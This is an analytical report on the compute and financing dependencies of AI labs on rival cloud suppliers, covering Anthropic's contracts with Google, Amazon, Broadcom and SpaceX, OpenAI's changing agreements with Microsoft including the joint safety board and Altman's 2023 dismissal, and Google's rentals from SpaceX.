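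Buying computing power elsewhere at short notice is expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $2.0 billion of charges for its donation-matching programme and $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments, which "costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its long contracts. The short-term compute made up about half of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure that quarter. It probably came mostly from SpaceX's Colossus, since SpaceX received about $5 billion from its largest customer in the same quarter. A late delivery by a supplier could force Anthropic to rent more compute at these higher prices, possibly from another competitor.

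Anthropic has less leverage over its suppliers than the size of its contracts suggests. A customer can usually threaten to spend less, but Anthropic has already committed to minimum spending. It can only threaten to go elsewhere for capacity beyond those minimums or for capacity in the 2030s.

That threat matters more to the cloud divisions than to the companies that own them. Sean calculated that Anthropic's commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of the AWS backlog, the value of services customers have agreed to buy but AWS has not yet provided. The minimum for Google averages $16.5 billion a year, or about 13% of Google Cloud's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Alphabet as a whole depends far less on Anthropic. The head of Google Cloud would presumably argue hard against damaging such a large customer, but Alphabet could afford to overrule that objection.

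### Chips that competitors design

Anthropic would find it harder to replace Amazon's Trainium chips or Google's TPUs than Nvidia's GPUs. If Microsoft stopped renting Nvidia chips to Anthropic, another cloud company could supply the same kind. But Anthropic depends on Amazon for Trainium, and on Google and its chip partner Broadcom for TPUs.

Moving work from one kind of chip to another takes time. Engineers write a model's code in a fairly general form, and software called a compiler translates it into instructions for a particular chip. Engineers often rewrite the parts that most affect speed by hand for each kind of chip. Chips also differ in how much memory they have and how quickly they exchange data, so an efficient way to divide a model among thousands of Trainium chips may work badly on TPUs. The chips can also round numbers slightly differently, so engineers have to check that the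 model still learns properly. A finished model is easier to move than a training run that is under way.

Anthropic has already done much of this work. It uses Trainium, TPUs, and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD. It told investors that it manages all four chip families "as a single, fungible pool", meaning that one kind of machine can stand in for another. That is believable for everyday scheduling, because the software can send requests to another kind of chip if one is busy or breaks down.

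The pool would help much less if Anthropic lost a whole supplier, because work can move only to machines that have room for it. Anthropic was short of computing power for much of 2026, so it would have had few spare machines. It could protect its most important work only by slowing or stopping other work.

The contract probably ties Anthropic to Amazon more tightly than the software does, because Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments even if moving the work cost nothing. Its April agreement with Amazon covers Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option to buy later generations. If Trainium4 proved disappointing, Anthropic would have to weigh the better performance of other chips against the money it had already promised Amazon.

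Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Neither Nvidia nor AMD sells a direct competitor to Claude, so using their chips reduces Anthropic's dependence on competitors' technology. But Anthropic rents many of its Nvidia chips from SpaceX and Microsoft, so a competitor still owns or controls the machines. To be independent of competitors, Anthropic would need to get both its chips and its data centres from companies that do not build frontier models. Its deals with neoclouds such as CoreWeave come closest to this.

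### Shares without votes, and money in stages

Google, Amazon and Microsoft cannot use their shares to take control of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one. The holders are "primarily strategic business partners". If a partner sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which carry one vote each.

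Buying voting shares would not give a supplier control either. A company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Amazon has agreed to hold no more than 12% of Anthropic, and Google no more than 14.99%. But Zinner points out that each investor can waive its own limit, so the limits protect Anthropic less than the voting rules do.

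The suppliers may have more influence through money they have promised but not yet paid. Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more until December 2030. To get this money, Anthropic must meet revenue targets and certain conditions in its compute agreements with other companies. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded those revenue levels. If it missed the revenue targets, perhaps because it had paused a release for safety reasons, Google could defer the related funding. The amount available falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses its option to buy shares alongside the public offering.

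Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same shares in April and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) had put the further amount at up to $20 billion. Amazon releases the money $5 billion at a time as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. This gives Anthropic another reason to expand at Amazon rather than elsewhere.

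It is hard to judge how demanding these conditions are. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic published the financing agreements with its prospectus but blacked out Google's revenue targets and the capacity amounts in Amazon's milestones. If Amazon's milestones depend on capacity that Amazon must deliver, a late delivery could also delay its investment. Amazon has less control over when the milestones are met if they depend only on what Anthropic orders.

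Amazon has a further advantage as a lender. It holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic, which the companies had expected to turn into shares, but converting the remaining amount would have taken Amazon above its 12% limit. When the loans come due, Amazon can collect them through a "set-off", keeping money it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. If Anthropic were short of cash, Amazon could recover part of its loans this way, while most lenders would have to wait for Anthropic to pay.

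None of this gives Google or Amazon much power over Anthropic at present. Their undrawn financing is at most $35 billion, and Anthropic had nearly four times that in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could refuse the money if the conditions became unacceptable. Refusing would be much harder if Anthropic's revenue fell and its later compute payments came due. It would also be most likely to miss Google's targets then.

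### Whether a supplier would harm a company it partly owns

Google and Amazon have made large gains on their stakes in Anthropic. Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Rijo. In the second quarter it recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mainly from Anthropic, according to Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year* (2026). This non-operating income was almost twice Amazon's operating income of $27.5 billion for the quarter.

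Fortune (2026) reported in July that Alphabet had an even larger second-quarter gain of $99 billion on its investments, mostly from Anthropic and SpaceX. Alphabet did not disclose how much came from each. The gains made up about two-thirds of its earnings per share.

These sums suggest that Google and Amazon have good reason to avoid the most extreme forms of sabotage, such as cutting off Anthropic's computing power. A supplier that did so would reduce the value of its own shares in Anthropic, and might also lose a large cloud customer and the fees from selling Claude. But a supplier could still do a lot of damage before its losses as a shareholder outweighed its gains as a competitor.

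Suppose Google owned 14.99% of Anthropic, the most its limit allows. If Google delivered chips late and this cut Anthropic's value by $100 billion, Google would lose about $15 billion and other shareholders would lose the rest. Ignoring any effect on its cloud business, Google would gain overall if the delay raised Gemini's value by more than $15 billion. That would depend partly on where Anthropic's customers went. If most moved to ChatGPT, the delay would reduce the value of Google's investment and mainly benefit OpenAI.

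The minimum payments make this problem worse. Google would still be entitled to its $121.3 billion if Anthropic grew slowly or lost customers, and would risk losing that money only if Anthropic became unable to pay. Google therefore has a very strong reason not to bankrupt Anthropic, but a much weaker reason not to slow it down.

Owning shares in Anthropic also does little to stop a supplier from bargaining hard. If Google charged Anthropic $1 billion more for extra capacity, it would receive the whole $1 billion, while its stake would lose roughly $150 million in value. The exact loss would depend on how investors reacted, but a supplier with a small stake nearly always gains by charging the company more.

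The argument from ownership is stronger for Amazon, whose models compete less with Claude. Amazon would gain less if Anthropic's customers left, and it could lose a lot on its investment. Microsoft's interests are more complicated because it also has a close relationship with OpenAI, which could gain many of the customers Anthropic lost.

A large company does not always act in its shareholders' interest. The people at Google who build Gemini need chips, and their success depends on Gemini, so they have little reason to care about a gain in Alphabet's investment portfolio. Unless senior managers step in, Google could give the next batch of TPUs to Gemini even when Alphabet would make more money by serving Anthropic.

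Gains on shares can also disappear. Alphabet had a net loss of $8.66 billion on its equity investments in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). It is unclear how much of the loss came from Anthropic. A supplier that sold its shares after the public offering would lose nothing as an owner if Anthropic suffered, but it could still be running Anthropic's machines under a contract lasting until 2033 or 2036.

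### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic's main plan for depending less on its competitors is Anthropic Direct, its programme of leased data centres run by outside partners. It expects the programme to "represent a growing share" of its compute spending and to save money in the long run. The data centres would be dedicated to Anthropic, and no competing AI developer would run them, which should reduce what those developers can learn about its work.

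However, much of the equipment will use Google's technology. Forlini puts the rent for Anthropic Direct at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report, gives the same figure for a five-year lease of TPU capacity. Google and Broadcom have worked together on several generations of TPUs. Rijo puts Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom at $161.2 billion, and interest may explain some of the difference.

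Anthropic Direct helps most once the chips are installed. If Google then wanted more TPUs for Gemini, it could not simply reassign machines it did not own in a building it did not run. In Google's own data centres, Anthropic has to rely on the contract to prevent this.

Google may still have a lot of influence before delivery. It helps decide what each generation of TPU can do and when it will be ready. If factories could not make enough TPUs for everyone, Google's orders would compete with Anthropic's. Google also develops important software for TPUs, so Anthropic might depend on Google for improvements to it even after installing the chips. These problems would return every few years, when Anthropic needed a new generation.

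### Broadcom's loans and guarantees

Broadcom does not build a competitor to Claude, so it has no obvious reason to want Anthropic to fail. Reuters expects Anthropic to become Broadcom's largest compute customer in 2027. But Broadcom also lends Anthropic money to rent Broadcom's equipment, and Anthropic warned investors that these roles as supplier and lender create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect its access to computing power.

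Under an agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes, a form of debt, in place of cash rent. This would cover about a third of the $125.2 billion lease. Anthropic can use the notes only to pay this rent. They carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years at the lower rate and $1.9 billion at the higher one. The notes can also be converted into Anthropic shares.

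Broadcom's credit would let Anthropic postpone part of its rent when it is short of cash, but might not help if Anthropic fails to meet its obligations. Anthropic told investors that some failures to pay or perform could make a large part of its lease obligations due at once and also limit its ability to use the $42 billion to cover them.

Broadcom is also helping other companies finance the chips. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. The banks and Blackstone, an investment firm, are providing $63 billion. Broadcom has agreed to support the equipment's future value, up to the amount of the loans that are repaid first, so it carries some of the risk that the chips will be worth much less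 than the lenders expect. Without that support, the lenders would probably have charged more or lent less.

Broadcom's support for financing lets Anthropic expand faster than it could if lenders relied on Anthropic's credit alone. It also gives Broadcom, a chip supplier, a large role in whether Anthropic Direct can grow. If Broadcom stopped supporting new financing, Anthropic would have to use more of its own cash or find lenders willing to take the full risk.

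A guarantee from Google would be more worrying. A landlord would be more willing to build for Anthropic if Google promised to pay the rent whenever Anthropic could not. But a guarantor often asks for rights in return, such as the right to take over the lease after a missed payment. Google could then end up with the data centre just when Anthropic was weakest, even though Google had neither built nor run it. Anthropic could reduce this danger by making sure another customer or lender had the first right to take over the lease.

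Anthropic could depend less on Google's chip designs by using more Nvidia or AMD chips, which its software already supports, in its own data centres. It could not use Broadcom's $42 billion to buy these chips, because those notes cover only the rent on equipment that Anthropic leases from Broadcom.

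## OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft

In its first years as a commercial company, OpenAI relied on Microsoft as its only cloud supplier. Microsoft was also its largest investor, held a licence to its models and took a share of its revenue. The two companies have since loosened these ties in stages, and they now compete more directly. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that Microsoft introduced its own frontier models in June 2026, and *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) reports further releases in November.

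### How the agreements changed

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI agreed from the start to use Microsoft's Azure as its only cloud. In 2020, Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT.

Microsoft was also taking a risk. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 that the investment was a "one-way door", according to GeekWire. Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for itself, so its own AI teams did not get one. Nadella said this meant "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In April 2022 he had written to colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen Microsoft's software for its personal computers in the 1980s, and Microsoft later overtook IBM.

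Nadella testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose and Microsoft of helping it do so. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) describes many terms of the 2023 agreement that the trial made public. Microsoft had exclusive rights to sell OpenAI's technology and could place 20 of its own engineers inside the company, which Nadella acknowledged would make one in ten engineers there a Microsoft employee. Microsoft also had a claim on OpenAI's future profits, up to a target of $92 billion on its total investment of $13 billion. From 2025 the target would rise by 20% a year, doubling in about four years.

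The board of OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled the business under the deal with Microsoft and could dismiss its chief executive without Microsoft's consent, as it did in November 2023. Fortune (2023), which had seen documents on the deal, therefore overstated Microsoft's power when it wrote ten months earlier that OpenAI would effectively have to hand over control to Microsoft until it had earned enough to pay its investors.

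In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing power and took a right of first refusal instead, so OpenAI could go elsewhere only if Microsoft declined. This suited both companies for a while, because OpenAI wanted more data centres than Microsoft was willing to build.

The right of first refusal lasted only nine months. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that Microsoft had given it up. OpenAI could now rent computing power from anyone, but it had also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. At the same time, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft's capped claim on profits became an ordinary stake of about 27%, then worth roughly $135 billion.

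OpenAI still had to keep its API, the service that lets other companies build its models into their own software, on Azure except for US national security customers, but its other products could run on any cloud. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud company, though new products must appear on Azure first "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Read literally, this exception applies only if both conditions hold, so Microsoft might be able to delay a product that it wanted to support but could not yet.

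| Agreement | Microsoft's supply rights | Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology | Microsoft's financial interest | What OpenAI could do without Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2022 | only cloud supplier | exclusive licence to GPT-3 from 2020 | capped share of profits | develop and sell models, but run them only on Azure |
| 2023 | only cloud supplier | exclusive commercial rights | share of revenue; profits up to a $92 billion target | much the same |
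| January 2025 | first refusal on new capacity | largely unchanged | largely unchanged | add capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined |
| October 2025 | $250 billion Azure commitment; API only on Azure | models and products until 2032 | about 27% of the shares; share of revenue | rent from anyone; sell most non-API products on any cloud |
| April 2026 | new products on Azure first | same licence, no longer exclusive | shares; capped share of revenue until 2030 | sell every product on any cloud |

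The April agreement also ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, up to a cap that the companies did not publish. GeekWire cited a report that the cap is $38 billion.

### The joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI traded computing power for technology, and also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to decide whether powerful models were ready for use. Microsoft dated the board's review processes to 2021 in its account of its safety policies. According to OpenAI (2023), each company needed the board's approval to deploy a model above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the first model to reach that level. The board did not review decisions to train a model, so it could not stop either company from building a dangerous one.

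This gave Microsoft a formal say over its customer's releases, and gave OpenAI a say over Microsoft's. OpenAI needed that say because Microsoft was the only outside company with which it shared the weights of its most powerful models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. Microsoft also had its own data centres, so OpenAI probably had no technical means of stopping it from deploying GPT-4 and had to rely on the contract and the joint board.

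Microsoft bypassed the joint board at least once. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not tell his own directors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had told The New York Times about the test in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that some had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand.

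Microsoft confirmed the main fact, though much of the surrounding story comes from people who had fallen out with Altman. The joint board relied on each company to submit its own plans for review, so if Microsoft didn't submit one, OpenAI might find out only after people had begun using the model.

OpenAI's nonprofit directors also had trouble learning what the joint board had decided. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later discovered that it had approved only one. Neither company mentioned the joint board when announcing the agreements of October 2025 and April 2026, and it is unclear whether the board still reviews models.

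### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, left with him. Both returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against Altman resigned.

The directors did not cite a safety incident as their reason for removing Altman. Toner testified in 2026 that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Fortune, 2026). The GPT-4 approvals had damaged the board's trust in him, and Luciano-Adams lists safety protocols among the directors' concerns. But the board was not trying to stop a particular model. The episode is therefore evidence about whether a supplier can make it harder for a board to use its legal powers, and only indirect evidence about whether a supplier would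 obstruct a safety decision.

By 18 November, Microsoft's lawyers were already drawing up papers for a new company to house OpenAI's departing staff. Nadella offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employee who wanted to follow them. In court, he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion to bring them over but denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). Courthouse News reported that he also wanted to keep them from joining Google or Musk's xAI, or from starting their own company.

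More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Many were loyal to Altman, and they also had money at stake. Investors had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would probably have fallen through if the company had collapsed. Staff would therefore have had good reasons to want Altman back even if Microsoft had done nothing.

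Ordinarily, though, the shares would also have been a reason to stay. An employee who resigned could lose most of a fortune, and if enough people left, everyone else could too. Microsoft's offer made leaving much less costly. Much of the $29 billion would presumably have gone to replace the value of the shares employees gave up.

The offer also depended on Microsoft's position as OpenAI's supplier and licensee. Any rich company could have promised high salaries, but AI researchers also need thousands of chips, and Microsoft had them. Google had chips too, but OpenAI staff who went there would have had to leave their models behind, while at Microsoft they could have continued with much of the same technology. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that week that Microsoft had the people, computing power, data and rights to carry on if OpenAI disappeared.

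Toner's testimony is the best evidence that the offer affected the board. She said it "changed the calculus for us" because it made the employees' threat to leave much more credible and gave Altman more leverage. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had accused Altman in a memo of a "consistent pattern of lying" and had helped to remove him, but then signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He later testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

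Both Toner and Nadella had reasons to tell the story as they did. For Toner, blaming Microsoft draws attention away from the board's mistakes, especially its failure to explain the dismissal. Nadella said he could not get a clear answer from the directors, and apparently OpenAI's employees could not either. Nadella was defending Microsoft against a claim that it had helped to engineer a coup. His account still supports Toner's on an important point. He said he made the offer because he expected employees to leave in large numbers, so the threat existed before Microsoft stepped in.

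Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made the revolt much harder for the board to resist, though Microsoft probably did not cause it. Without the offer, some employees would have followed Altman to a new company, which would have had to raise money, find chips and train models from scratch. Others might have waited to see what happened. The directors might still have lost, but they would have had more time to explain their decision and find a chief executive whom the staff would accept.

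The board was in danger because Microsoft could offer OpenAI's staff nearly everything they had at OpenAI. Microsoft did not need to threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing power, and Nadella was trying to assure customers that their services would continue. A neocloud such as CoreWeave could not have made the same offer, because it had chips but no licence to OpenAI's models and no AI lab for the staff to join. SpaceX would find it difficult to make such an offer to Anthropic's staff today, because SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic leave Anthropic owning its models.

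Microsoft also had some influence over who joined OpenAI's new board. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, whom OpenAI later appointed. Nadella said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. He had proposed mostly business leaders because, he testified, "I didn't think the challenge was safety."

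The jury found that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so the trial did not settle whether Microsoft had behaved improperly. Musk said he would appeal.

### Terms tied to artificial general intelligence

OpenAI had one source of contractual leverage over Microsoft. Several of Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had publicly defined as AI able to do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had built AGI, and its decision could end or change Microsoft's rights, according to Fortune (2025).

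Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's most advanced technology just as that technology became most valuable. It was also barred from pursuing AGI without OpenAI, as TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* noted, so it might have had no comparable technology of its own. Musk's lawyer told the court that the 2023 agreement had already extended Microsoft's access to include AGI. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement in October 2025 that Microsoft's rights "now" included models built after AGI. The 2023 terms may have covered some AGI technology, but only until AGI was formally declared.

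The terms were presumably meant, originally, to let the nonprofit keep control of a technology too important to leave to an investor. But they also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early, which Microsoft reportedly worried it would do. Microsoft had a reason to dispute any such declaration, however good the evidence. A declaration that a model had matched human ability would also be an important safety warning, and outsiders would have struggled to tell whether OpenAI was issuing a warning or trying to escape a contract.

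OpenAI's power to declare AGI was probably more useful as a threat than it would have been if used. While OpenAI depended on Azure, ending Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI would have antagonised the company that ran nearly all its models, and would not have given OpenAI any chips of its own. OpenAI could still use the threat when it needed something from Microsoft, such as support for its restructuring in 2025.

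The October 2025 agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration. The companies did not say in their announcement who would choose the experts or how they would test for AGI. Verification would no longer end Microsoft's licence to models and products, which would run until 2032 in any case, with "appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after AGI. It would still end three things:

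- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology and to host its API
- OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft
- Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030

The research licence also covers models that OpenAI builds only for research or internal use. Microsoft can therefore have rights to a competitor's systems that the public has never seen.

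Microsoft now faced a weaker threat from OpenAI and was free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, its models would be subject to computing limits. The companies published no figures, but said the limits were well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The limits would therefore not have prevented Microsoft from building a serious competitor to OpenAI's existing models.

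The April 2026 agreement removed most of the remaining effects of a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI now makes its revenue-share payments until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to the cap, and Microsoft's licence is now non-exclusive whether or not anyone has built AGI. As Quartz (2026) pointed out, Microsoft can work out what it is owed without considering whether OpenAI has reached AGI. The April announcement did not mention the research licence, so a finding of AGI may still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods early.

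OpenAI now has much less to gain financially from claiming AGI, and Microsoft has less to lose. OpenAI's motives for making such a claim would therefore be easier to trust than in 2024. OpenAI has also lost a way to pressure Microsoft, but it has less need for it now that it can rent computing power elsewhere.

### OpenAI's move to other suppliers

The October agreement allowed OpenAI to buy computing power from Amazon, and in November 2025 it agreed to buy $38 billion worth over seven years. In February 2026, the companies added $100 billion over eight years to the deal, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. The April agreement let OpenAI offer its full range of products to Amazon's cloud customers. OpenAI also rents computing power from Google.

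Amazon builds its own models, so OpenAI has partly replaced dependence on one competitor with dependence on several. Oracle and CoreWeave do not sell frontier models. OpenAI's contract with Oracle is reportedly worth about $300 billion over roughly five years, more than its latest commitment to Azure. Its contracts with CoreWeave, signed during 2025, are worth up to $22.4 billion. Oracle and CoreWeave may have more trouble raising money to build data centres than Microsoft or Amazon.

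Microsoft is still a very large supplier to OpenAI, which is paying it more than ever even as it signs contracts with Microsoft's competitors. OpenAI brought Microsoft $24.1 billion of revenue in the year to June 2026, counting both Azure services and revenue-share payments, according to CentrumXP's summary of Microsoft's annual report. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the figure was $10 billion in the following quarter alone, or about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

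Microsoft also has a lot to lose. Its annual report listed $678 billion of business that commercial customers had contracted for but not yet received. OpenAI's $250 billion commitment equals more than a third of that, a much larger share than Anthropic accounts for at Amazon's cloud business. Microsoft would find it very hard to replace OpenAI, which also owed it $6 billion in unpaid bills.

Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI gives it another reason for restraint. The stake should be worth about $200 billion, since OpenAI representatives testified that the 26% owned by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that still controls the company, was approaching that value. Little of this value appears in Microsoft's profits, because Microsoft mainly records its share of OpenAI's results. It reported a net gain of $6.5 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, after a net loss of $4.8 billion the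 year before. Amazon, which accounts for its Anthropic stake differently, recorded far larger gains.

OpenAI depends less on Microsoft for computing power than it did in 2023, when it had no other supplier if Microsoft delivered chips late or gave its own teams priority. It can now turn to several other companies, though they might not have enough machines ready, and OpenAI would still owe Microsoft for the Azure services it has promised to buy.

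The change is much smaller for OpenAI's technology. Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, and it now has the right to build AGI on its own and an AI lab trying to do so. If OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive again, Microsoft could still offer the staff computing power and the use of many of the same models. OpenAI's contracts with Amazon and Oracle would not prevent that. Microsoft would have more reason to hesitate than in 2023, because an exodus would destroy much of the value of its shares in OpenAI and endanger the $250 billion it expects OpenAI to spend on Azure. But it could avoid those losses by helping the staff get their chief executive back, which is how the 2023 dispute ended.

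## Google as both customer and supplier of its rivals

Google rents computing power to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all of which build models that compete with Gemini. In June 2026 it also agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, another rival. SpaceX rents far more chips to Anthropic than to Google, and Meta has discussed becoming another of Anthropic's suppliers. Several of these companies could therefore hurt one another, which might make each of them more careful. But they differ greatly in how much they would lose and how quickly they could recover.

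### The contract with SpaceX

SpaceX disclosed the agreement on 5 June, the day the companies signed it, in a supplement to the prospectus for its share sale. Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, and paid a lower fee before October while SpaceX brought the machines into service. The price also covers ordinary processors, memory and other components. The full monthly payments total $30.4 billion over 33 months, which headlines rounded to $30 billion.

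Google has committed to much less than the headline figure, as *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) pointed out when the filing appeared. After 31 December 2026, either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. If Google gave notice on 1 January, it could leave around the start of April 2027. By then it would have paid about $5.5 billion at the full rate plus the lower early fees, which together come to less than a fifth of the headline figure.

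SpaceX's accounts support this narrower reading. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) put contracted sales from its new cloud agreements at $14.1 billion, although the headline values of the Anthropic and Google deals alone totalled about $75 billion. The smaller figure is close to what SpaceX's customers would have owed if each had left at the first opportunity under the terms in force in June: about $7 billion from Anthropic, $5.5 billion from Google, and about $900 million from Reflection, a start-up that develops open-source models and signed a similar contract that month. Google's early fees could account for most of the remainder. SpaceX may have calculated its total differently, but it was evidently not counting on all three customers staying until 2029.

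Google had the right to leave the contract if the chips were not available by 30 September. Leaving would have released it from paying but would not have given it any computing power, so the right was worth most to a customer that could manage without the machines. SpaceX apparently delivered at least some of them by the deadline, because *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists Google among the customers whose leases contributed to SpaceX's AI revenue in the third quarter.

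Under its deal with SpaceX, Google keeps ownership of its content, AI models and related data, according to a filing described in PYMNTS's *SpaceX Lands Multi-Year Google Cloud Deal* (2026). Anthropic has the same protection in its SpaceX contracts. But Google pays more than twice Anthropic's original price for each chip, about $8,400 per GPU per month based on figures in Fortune (2026). Google is probably renting newer chips, since many of Anthropic's were in the older Colossus 1. It may also be paying more because it signed later, when SpaceX had less spare capacity.

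### Why Google rents at all

Google told reporters that it wanted "bridge capacity" to meet rising demand for Gemini Enterprise, its AI service for businesses, according to The Next Web. A company can own an enormous number of chips and still be short of them for a year or two, because new data centres take time to build and it has already promised much of its existing capacity to others. A contract running to mid-2029 would be long for a temporary arrangement, but the right to leave in 2027 makes Google's description believable.

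The size of the contract is also consistent with a temporary shortage. Chowdhry, in *SpaceX*, put Google's capital spending at $180 billion to $190 billion, and the SpaceX contract costs about $11 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that. SpaceX's machines would add about 7% to Google DeepMind's computing power, as Epoch AI estimated it for the end of 2025, if they were H100s, and perhaps 17% if they were the newest kind. Google would notice losing them, but it could still train and run Gemini.

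Google's role as a supplier helps explain why it became a customer. It has promised Anthropic large numbers of its TPU chips for years ahead and cannot take them back when demand for Gemini Enterprise rises. Renting Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX lets Google keep supplying a competitor while serving its own customers. Google may still make money overall if its long-term TPU contracts earn enough to cover the high price of short-term GPUs.

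At the end of November, Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, reported Musk's claim that Google wants more of SpaceX's compute. Musk has an obvious reason to advertise demand for SpaceX's machines, especially just before his largest customers become free to leave. If he is right, though, SpaceX would find it easier to replace Anthropic, and could ask for a higher price when the locked periods in Anthropic's contracts end.

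### Google's supply to OpenAI and Meta

In January 2025, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing power, and OpenAI soon turned to Google. Reuters reported in June that the two companies had concluded a cloud deal in May after several months of talks. The first reports relied on anonymous sources, but OpenAI provided firmer evidence in July when it added Google Cloud to its public list of suppliers for ChatGPT. The companies did not publish the deal's price or capacity.

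It is less clear which chips OpenAI uses. The technology news site The Information reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had begun renting TPUs to run ChatGPT. OpenAI then said it was testing some TPUs but had no active plans to use them at scale, so most of the capacity at that point was presumably Nvidia GPUs. The Information also cited a Google Cloud employee who said Google was not offering OpenAI its most powerful TPUs. One unnamed employee's account is weak evidence, but a supplier could practise this kind of favouritism without breaking a contract. Google would also have had reason to be cautious, because ChatGPT competes with Gemini and Google's search engine.

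OpenAI still rents computing power from Google, but it has since signed far larger contracts with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon, so Google is probably not its most important supplier.

Meta signed its first large agreement with Google in August 2025. News reports valued it at more than $10 billion over six years and described it as mainly for AI infrastructure, including servers, storage and networking. By November, according to The Information, Meta was also in talks about renting TPUs from Google's cloud in 2026 and installing them in its own data centres from 2027. In February 2026, The Information reported that Meta had signed a multibillion-dollar agreement to rent TPUs, while talks about buying them continued.

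Meta would depend less on Google if it bought and installed TPUs than if it rented them, but it would still need Google's software and future chips. Anthropic will have much the same need in the data centres it leases.

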